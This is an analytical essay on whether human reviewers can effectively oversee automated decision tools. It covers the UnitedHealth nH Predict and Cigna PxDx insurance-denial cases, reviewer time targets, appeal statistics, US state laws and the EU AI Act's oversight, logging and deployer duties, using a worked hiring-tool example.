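Families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man whose plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation after he broke his leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal law overrode most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two proceed that rest on what the insurance contracts promised.

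*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, written by a critic of the industry in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, covers the case up to October 2026. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. The case then moved towards a decision on whether the families can represent other patients. Neither court has decided what reviewers did.

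### How a time limit discourages disagreement

Reviewers can face the same pressure when the recommendation comes from a person. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna until 2022, describes reviewing cases that nurses had marked for denial. She found serious mistakes. One nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's, and another had recommended refusing a scan after recording the wrong body part.

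Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet that compared their output. It listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna says that this was the average time such decisions took, while Day and others understood it as a maximum. The reporters worked out a formula that exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors listed:

score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked.

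In 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. For cases allotted four minutes, a 70% score allows an average of 5.7 minutes each. Suppose a doctor takes four minutes to agree with the nurse and 20 to disagree, because disagreeing requires searching the records and writing a new justification. The doctor could then disagree in at most about 11% of cases and still score 70%. To score 100%, the doctor could never disagree. If nurses were wrong in 15% of cases, a doctor who corrected every error would miss the 70% target.

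Cigna disputes much of this. It says the formula may be inaccurate, that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, and that pay does not depend on denials or speed. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager told her the number of cases she handled was one factor in raises and bonuses. Cigna also argues that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because a denial takes more work. Day and another former medical director say denying was quicker, since the nurse had already written the text. Either way, a time limit pushes doctors towards the decision that takes less work.

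Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes the general point that productivity targets can make it rational to defer to a machine. A reviewer who disagrees immediately loses time and standing in appraisals, while the benefit goes to a patient the reviewer will never meet. A better screen doesn't change these incentives. People needed about half a minute to decide with the linked summary that Hossain and colleagues tested, so a manager who allowed 15 seconds would probably lose most of the summary's benefit.

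### From 50 cases a day to 500

A company can create the same pressure without setting any target, by sending more cases to the same people. Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day for reviews, or 1,800 minutes between them, and need 12 minutes to read a file properly. Suppose also that the AI's recommendation is wrong in 5% of cases, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in files they read and none in the rest.

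| | 50 cases a day | 500 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time available per case | 36 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Files the team can read properly | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations | 2.5 | 25 |
| Errors caught | 2 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 0.5 | 19 |

The number of cases rises tenfold, but missed errors rise 38-fold because the detection rate falls from 80% to 24%. The company would need 17 reviewers to read every file. Meanwhile, any report that counts completed cases would show a tenfold rise in each reviewer's productivity.

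The table assumes that reviewers read 150 files chosen at random and approve the other 350 unread. They could do better by reading the files most likely to contain errors, if they can tell which those are. They might also skim all 500, which could work better or worse. A company that can't hire more reviewers should choose openly which cases get a full reading and record the rest as automatic decisions, so that nobody assumes a reviewer read them.

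### Auditing time, targets and authority

An auditor can start by timing a few experienced reviewers as they read a random set of files with no deadline, then compare their times with those in the logs. The most useful figure is the share of decisions that took less time than the fastest careful reader needed, because an average can hide rushed decisions. Logs should also show whether the reviewer opened the file and how many decisions were submitted at the same moment. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds, which would be obvious in such a log. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

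The next step is to collect everything that shows reviewers what their employer values, including scorecards, bonus rules, appraisal forms and managers' emails. A policy of "thorough, objective, independent" reviews has little effect if the monthly scorecard lists only volume. Day repeatedly asked how Cigna measured quality and how often appeals overturned its doctors' decisions, and says that nobody would tell her. An auditor should ask the same questions.

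To check reviewers' authority to disagree with the system, the auditor can list those who did so most often and find out what happened to their pay, workload and jobs. If they fared worse than colleagues with similar cases, the other reviewers will have noticed. Someone may disagree often because of poor judgement, so the auditor also needs to know whether the disagreements were right. If nobody ever disagrees, the auditor has to find out why.

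Interviews help explain the records. The auditor should speak to reviewers in confidence, without managers present, and ask each to describe the last case in which they disagreed. Former employees may speak more freely, although some have a grievance. Cigna calls Day a "disgruntled former employee", but the reporters could check parts of her account against emails, a recorded call and the spreadsheets.

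### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

Critics of both companies often point out that most appeals succeed. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the UnitedHealth lawsuit. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs base that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

People who appeal may have stronger cases, more help or more at stake than those who don't, so they are not a random sample. Some also win because their doctor sends in documents that the first reviewer never had. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal, *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, and every appeal is decided correctly, then the share of denials that were wrong lies between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*). The table applies this to three sets of figures, the first from a congressional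 inquiry that ProPublica reported.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Wrong denials per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | about 20% | about 80% | 160 to 960 |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% | at least 96, at most nearly all |
| nH Predict, as plaintiffs allege | about 0.2% | about 90% | 2 to 1,000 |

The alleged figures for nH Predict are therefore compatible with almost any error rate. The 0.2% appeal rate also calls for caution, because it is far below the rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole. It matches a figure that PBS News Hour reported for more than 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021.

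Very high reversal rates are still a warning. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found plans reversed 97% of appealed denials for requests that naviHealth had processed. Most of those requests should probably have been approved without an appeal. But a low number of appeals doesn't show that an insurer's denials were right. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and a patient may well pay a small bill to avoid the trouble of appealing.

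Having outside doctors re-review a random sample of denials avoids this problem, because every denial is equally likely to be selected whether or not the patient complained. Suppose they re-examine 400 denials and judge 60 wrong. The estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11.5% to 18.5%. At 15 minutes a file, the review would take 100 hours, about as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 denials.

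The outside doctors shouldn't know what the insurer decided. The sample should include approvals, so that the doctors can't infer the decision and so that the review can also find treatment the insurer should have refused. Two doctors should judge each file separately, because doctors disagree about medical necessity. They should also record whether the original reviewer had the information needed to decide correctly. A reviewer who decided wrongly with that information in the file probably lacked time or a reason to look, but more time would not have helped if the information was missing.

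### What the laws require of the reviewer

When patients sued Cigna, California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna argued that its process complied because doctors approved or denied the claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California did not accept this argument because the plaintiffs alleged that the software had made the decision.

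California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer can't avoid the law by arguing that its system only matches codes. The tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and may not rely solely on data about a group of patients. A qualified professional must decide after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial on these grounds individually and use independent judgement.

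Federal guidance from February 2024 lets Medicare Advantage plans use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but plans may not end care based on that prediction alone. The Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* credits STAT's series with prompting new federal rules. These rules matter more than state law for a tool like nH Predict because federal law overrides much state regulation of Medicare plans.

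An auditor could use the California and Arizona rules to challenge a batch signature, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. The rules are less useful against the pressures that Day described. SB 1120 sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and doesn't forbid insurers from ranking their doctors by speed. It opens the software to inspection, but an inspector who looked only at the software wouldn't see the scorecard. The EU's AI Act goes a little further by requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence and authority.

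Enforcement is harder to judge from outside. Rucker and Armstrong reported that the US Labor Department was still examining practices like PxDx in April 2024. HealthLeaders later quoted Timothy Hauser, a senior official there, on an investigation into how insurers use and supervise doctors who repeatedly deny mental health coverage, and whether those doctors review cases fairly. The article also cites a warning that losing temporary funding could severely damage the agency's ability to enforce the rules. Requiring insurers to report review times, reviewers' targets and the results of random re-review would show regulators with limited staff where to investigate first.

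## The EU AI Act: what providers and deployers must be able to show

The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of decision than the American insurance laws do. It divides responsibility between the provider, which makes an AI system available, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Its oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use for hiring.

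Companies do not have to follow those rules yet. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment published that July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, also mentions a grace period for existing systems, so an employer with an older tool should check when the rules will apply to it.

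European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on human oversight, logging and transparency. If the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Without a cited standard, the provider has to justify its own choices, and there is little agreement on how to judge them. Gaube and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that compliance criteria were difficult to put into practice. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on this part of the Act, but it refers to the June 2024 text, which predates the amendment.

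### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14, the main rule, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do.

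Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring tool that shows what these mean in practice. Applicants record answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to interview in person. Suppose the tool also ranks applicants by score.

Overseers must first be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong. This tool transcribes poor recordings badly, and even worse when the applicant's first language is not English. An able applicant may get a low score because the software transcribed the answers wrongly. A manager who knows this can listen to the recording.

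They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though, since teaching students about the bias was only partly effective in Skitka's second experiment.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could mean that the applicant has a 62% chance of doing the job well, or that they scored higher than 62% of earlier applicants. It could also be neither a probability nor a percentile. A provider can test its explanation of the score by asking a few managers what 62 means.

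The fourth is the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to decide not to use the system in a particular case. This is hard to do with a ranking. If 300 people apply and the manager opens only the top 20 applications, a strong applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks 210th will stay there, because the manager can change the ranking but never sees a reason to.

Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For a machine, a safe state may mean standing still. For the hiring tool, it would mean that nobody receives a rejection until a person has looked at the application. Stopping the scoring would not be enough if another program kept sending rejection emails to everyone with a low score.

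### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to match the faces of passers-by against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not protect some of the people with most to lose from a false match.

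The second person helps more when the two checks are more independent. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if the second reviewer always agrees with the first. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, two independent reviewers will both confirm only 81% of them.

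The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) distinguishes two ways to organise a check by two people. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can judge without knowing what the other decided. Judging independently is better at keeping one person's mistake from influencing the other. The Act's word "separately" suggests this method, but the article does not explicitly forbid the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer.

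### Instructions, logs and the deployer's duties

A hiring manager can allow for a system's weaknesses only if the provider discloses them. The European Commission's *Article 13* therefore requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people. The hiring tool's instructions should warn that poor sound can reduce accuracy and give separate results for applicants whose first language is not English. Instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

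The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough. If applicants record their answers on the employer's equipment, this duty presumably includes supplying a decent microphone.

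The employer must also monitor the tool. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Before using a similar tool on its own staff, it would have to tell them and their representatives.

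Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short to find out whether the tool's selections were good, because a new employee may still be in training. An employer that wants to compare scores with later job performance would have to keep the records longer, within the limits of data-protection law. It may also need to record information that the tool doesn't, such as whether the manager played the recording.

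"Necessary support" could include enough time, but the article sets no minimum time per case or maximum workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could therefore train its managers well and still give them targets like those of Cigna's medical directors.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz and colleagues, sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The EDPS bases its advice on these conditions, although it calls the third "agency" and emphasises the freedom to override a decision. The table applies the conditions to the hiring manager and matches them with measures the EDPS recommends.

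| Condition | For the hiring manager | Measures that help |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can move an applicant up the list or stop the tool | Controls that work, and time to use them |
| Epistemic access (having the relevant information) | Can hear the recording and knows when the transcript may be wrong | Explanations, a clear screen, and training on cases the system got wrong |
| Self-control | Is not too tired or afraid to act on their own judgement | Fair working conditions, and no penalty for overriding |
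| Fitting intentions | Wants to choose fairly, not just fill the job quickly | A clear role, ethical training, and a workplace that values accountability |

The EDPS groups its measures into organisational, technical and personal ones. The organisational group is the largest and includes stable contracts, fair pay, enough time for each review, and training. The EDPS also says organisations should look for the causes of a failure in the whole system before they blame the operator. The technical measures are explanations and a clear interface. The EDPS notes that, for important decisions, many scholars prefer models simple enough for people to follow, such as a short series of yes-or-no rules, over complex models with an explanation added afterwards. The personal measures concern the operator's expertise and intentions, which an employer also influences through whom it hires and what it rewards.

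The first three conditions correspond fairly well to the Act. Article 14 covers the power to intervene, the information an overseer needs, and awareness of automation bias, while Article 26 adds training, authority and support. Neither article requires the overseer to have fitting intentions.

An inspector who checked only whether staff were trained and permitted to override Australia's Robodebt system might have found nothing wrong. Between 2016 and 2019, the system compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices over accuracy. In the EDPS's view, staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the system,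 but management had given them a different goal.

### Checking the hiring tool

For each duty, the employer needs a design feature, a check that the feature is present, and a test of whether it improves decisions. The table gives all three for four of these duties.

| Duty | Design feature | Check that it is present | Test that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | A warning when the transcript is probably unreliable | Upload a noisy recording and look for the warning on an ordinary manager's screen | Compare invitations for clear and noisy copies of the same answers |
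| Stay aware of automation bias | The manager rates some applicants before seeing their scores | Try to open the score first | Include wrong scores, and compare how many managers correct with and without this step |
| Override the output | Applicants with unreliable transcripts go to the manager whatever their rank | Give a test applicant a noisy recording and a low rank, and see whether the manager receives it | Count how many wrongly low-ranked applicants get an interview |
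| Assign trained and supported people | Practice on recordings that the tool misheard, and time set aside for reviews | Read the training records and compare the time allowed with the length of the recordings | Give trained and untrained managers the same set of applicants at a normal workload |

The warning about transcripts is based on one that Gaube and colleagues propose, which monitors sound quality and transcription errors. They also suggest that managers listen for accents and dialects that could mislead the tool. However, a message such as "strong accent detected" would draw attention to an applicant's background and might cause the discrimination it was meant to prevent. The wording "Transcript may be wrong, please listen" gives the manager the necessary information without mentioning the applicant's accent.

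To test the warning, the employer could have actors record 40 sets of answers, some strong and some weak, and make a second copy of each with background noise. Each manager would see only one copy of any set. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear recordings invited | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Noisy copies invited | 10 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

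The warning would then reduce the gap from 14 invitations to 5. The employer should also check that the 19 noisy copies belong mostly to the 24 applicants whom managers invited on clear recordings. If they don't, managers may be inviting anyone whose recording has a warning, including weak applicants.

Sending every applicant with an unreliable transcript to the manager, whatever their rank, takes much less time than a full review. If listening to an applicant takes ten minutes, all 300 would take 50 hours, while the 30 with unreliable transcripts would take five. The employer could spend three more hours on a random 18 of the other low-ranked applicants to help find mistakes that the warning misses. Asking managers to rate applicants before they see the score is the step that most needs testing, since a similar step did not help in the heart-sound study.

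### An experiment on discrimination

The Joint Research Centre's study of 1,400 professionals found no tendency to follow fair recommendations over unfair ones. This casts doubt on the common expectation that a human reviewer will protect applicants from a discriminatory tool. The EDPS adds that some participants received no recommendations, and that the researchers also held interviews and workshops.

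Participants tended to favour their company's interests even when the company had only implied them. The EDPS gives no effect sizes, so a small preference for the fair system remains possible.

If reviewers follow fair and unfair advice equally often, the outcome depends mostly on the tool. Suppose an employer invites 100 people from a pool with equal numbers of well-qualified women and men. A fair tool recommends 50 women, and an unfair one recommends 35. Managers follow 80% of the recommendations from either tool and divide the remaining 20 places evenly between women and men. They would invite 50 women with the fair tool and 38 with the unfair one, so their review would restore only 3 of the 15 places that women lost in the unfair tool's recommendations.

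One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A manager who reads one low score cannot tell that the tool gives lower scores to women in general. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers of oversight in their hiring example. A technician compares scores between groups over time and can stop the tool, and a compliance officer judges whether a difference is unfair. Without these layers, the employer would rely on the manager, who has the least information, to find the problem.

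Human review may still be useful despite the experiment's results, since a manager may catch a bad transcript or a missing qualification. But an employer should not use review as a reason to accept a tool that fails a fairness test. The employer should test the tool's recommendations by group before managers see them, then test the final decisions, since managers may also be biased.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

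In a 2022 paper on public agencies' use of algorithms, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, objected more broadly that people often cannot do what oversight rules expect of them. The rules can then make a flawed system look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person overseeing it as a safeguard. They also make it easier to blame that person when the system fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

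The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as an example of the danger. Some of Watson's recommendations were unsafe. IBM assumed that doctors would catch these, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge them.

Gaube and colleagues are more optimistic about oversight. Their 2026 framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They cite Green and agree that an overseer can create an illusion of control, and that some oversight may not be humanly possible, but they treat this as a reason to design oversight better. An organisation using their template writes down who monitors the system, which signals they watch, how they judge risks, and what they may do about them. It answers the same questions for the people who review single cases, those who watch the system over time, and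 those who enforce the rules.

They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people shared responsibility in a way that might lead each to leave a problem to the other, which is useful to know before the tool goes live. This finding doesn't show that organisations using the template cause less harm, which is how Gaube and colleagues say oversight should be judged.

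Green and the Dagstuhl group both want evidence that oversight works. They differ mainly on what should happen until someone has that evidence. Green would keep the agency from using the system, while the Dagstuhl group offers a way to plan and improve the oversight but leaves open what to do when oversight can't work.

For the hiring tool, the better answer depends on the type of error. A manager can discover a bad transcript by listening to the recording, so it makes sense to design and test a warning. But the manager can't tell from a recording whether the score predicts who will do the job well. If the model learned an irrelevant preference from the 1,000 earlier applicants, such as one for confident speakers, a better screen won't fix that. Green's demand for a justification in advance is stronger for this second type of error. The EDPS takes a similar view of some systems and says employers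 should reject emotion recognition in recruitment rather than rely on human oversight to reduce its risks.

### Evidence of effect or only a capability

The Act requires less evidence than Green does. Most of its oversight provisions concern what people are able to do or who they are, and don't address how well they decide.

| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
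| Article 14, the five abilities | A system that enables people to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate" | Whether they catch errors |
| Article 14, biometric identification | Two people who actually verify each match before anyone acts on it | Whether they are usually right |
| Article 13, accuracy | A level of accuracy based on tests of the system | How accurate people are when they use it |
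| Article 26, assigning overseers | People with competence, training, authority and support | Whether their decisions are better as a result |
| Article 26, monitoring | Suspending the system when there is reason to think it creates a risk | How many errors people miss before anyone notices the risk |

The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the provider's technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures that the system needs. A provider could presumably write this assessment by reasoning about risks, without testing any overseers.

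The word "effectively" in Article 14 is the best basis for demanding more. A regulator could argue that people cannot effectively oversee a hiring tool if trained managers in realistic conditions miss most of its errors. The provider might reply that it supplied everything on the list and that the employer gave its managers too little time. Langer and colleagues point out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Without an agreed measure, a regulator will find it easier to prove that a system lacks a stop button than to prove that nobody uses the button well.

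*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart may show who has the job, but not whether that person has the training or authority that Article 26 requires. An employer could offer much better evidence by keeping the results of the noisy-recording test, including the errors that managers missed and what the employer changed afterwards. It has until December 2027 to run the test, but would learn more by running it before buying the tool.
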